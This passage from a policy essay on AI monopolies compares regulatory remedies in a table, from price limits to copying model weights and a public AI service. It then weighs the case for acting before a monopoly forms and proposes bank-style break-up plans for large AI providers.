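| Price limits | Stop overcharging | No direct effect | Little effect |
| Equal access or common carriage | Rivals get the same terms | No direct effect | Owners have less power to exclude people |
| Data portability | Leaving costs less | Customers can escape faults they notice | Owners have less hold over customers |
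| Separating cloud or applications | Less reason to favour the owner's own products | The same model remains | The same people may still control the model |
| Copying the weights | More companies sell the model | The same at first, with a chance to diverge | Changes immediately if the owners are different |
| Supervising critical suppliers | Fewer interruptions | Inspectors may find faults and require changes | Inspectors may discover abuses |
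| A public AI service | Customers have another option | Different only if its developers train a different model | The government controls it instead of a company |

Price limits are the only measure in the table that affects little besides prices. The measures that do most to address values and control require regulators to inspect the company or put different people in charge, so they also give the government more power over AI. Independent inspectors and courts would be especially important if the government wanted to misuse the models.

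### Should governments act before a monopoly forms?

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act early. Antitrust cases deal with one company at a time after the harm has happened, and they take years. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, and the appeals were still under way more than six years later. In that time, AI companies could become rich and influential enough to prevent effective regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman also think the industry's basic structure is fairly stable, so the pace of change in AI doesn't rule out regulation. They expect rules such as shared technical standards to encourage innovation by helping small companies build on the services of large ones.

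They add that competition could help with problems such as bias and poor privacy, since customers who notice the difference might choose better products. They also suggest that regulators may be more effective if they address bias in the underlying models rather than in each application, which makes sense when thousands of applications share one model. They doubt that open-weight models can solve the whole problem, because the models' developers still depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

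The main argument against early intervention is that regulators may misjudge where the market is going. Within 14 months, the market had moved against Korinek and Vipra's 2023 forecast of a natural monopoly. A government that had divided OpenAI in 2023 would have broken up a company whose lead was about to disappear. Mehta similarly complained that the search case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball".

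The compliance costs on Hanson's list are another argument against new rules, but they support exempting small firms from expensive duties rather than avoiding every rule.

The industry seems stable in chips and cloud computing, where the same few companies have led for years, but much less so in models, where the ranking keeps changing. This supports acting sooner on access to cloud computing than on the price of models. Rules on portability and backup suppliers are also fairly safe to introduce early, because they are useful however the market develops and a government can repeal them if they fail. A break-up is much harder to reverse, and a mistaken one could replace one strong company with several weak ones.

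Governments could prepare for a break-up without ordering one. Since the 2008 financial crisis, large banks have had to write plans for closing down safely if they fail. Governments could require a large AI provider to write a similar plan, showing which systems its cloud, models and applications share, who would take over its contracts and how customers would keep working. Regulators could then make the provider separate some of those shared systems in advance. This would cost money even if no break-up ever happened, but a judge would later have less reason to refuse one on the grounds that the company's systems were too interconnected to divide.
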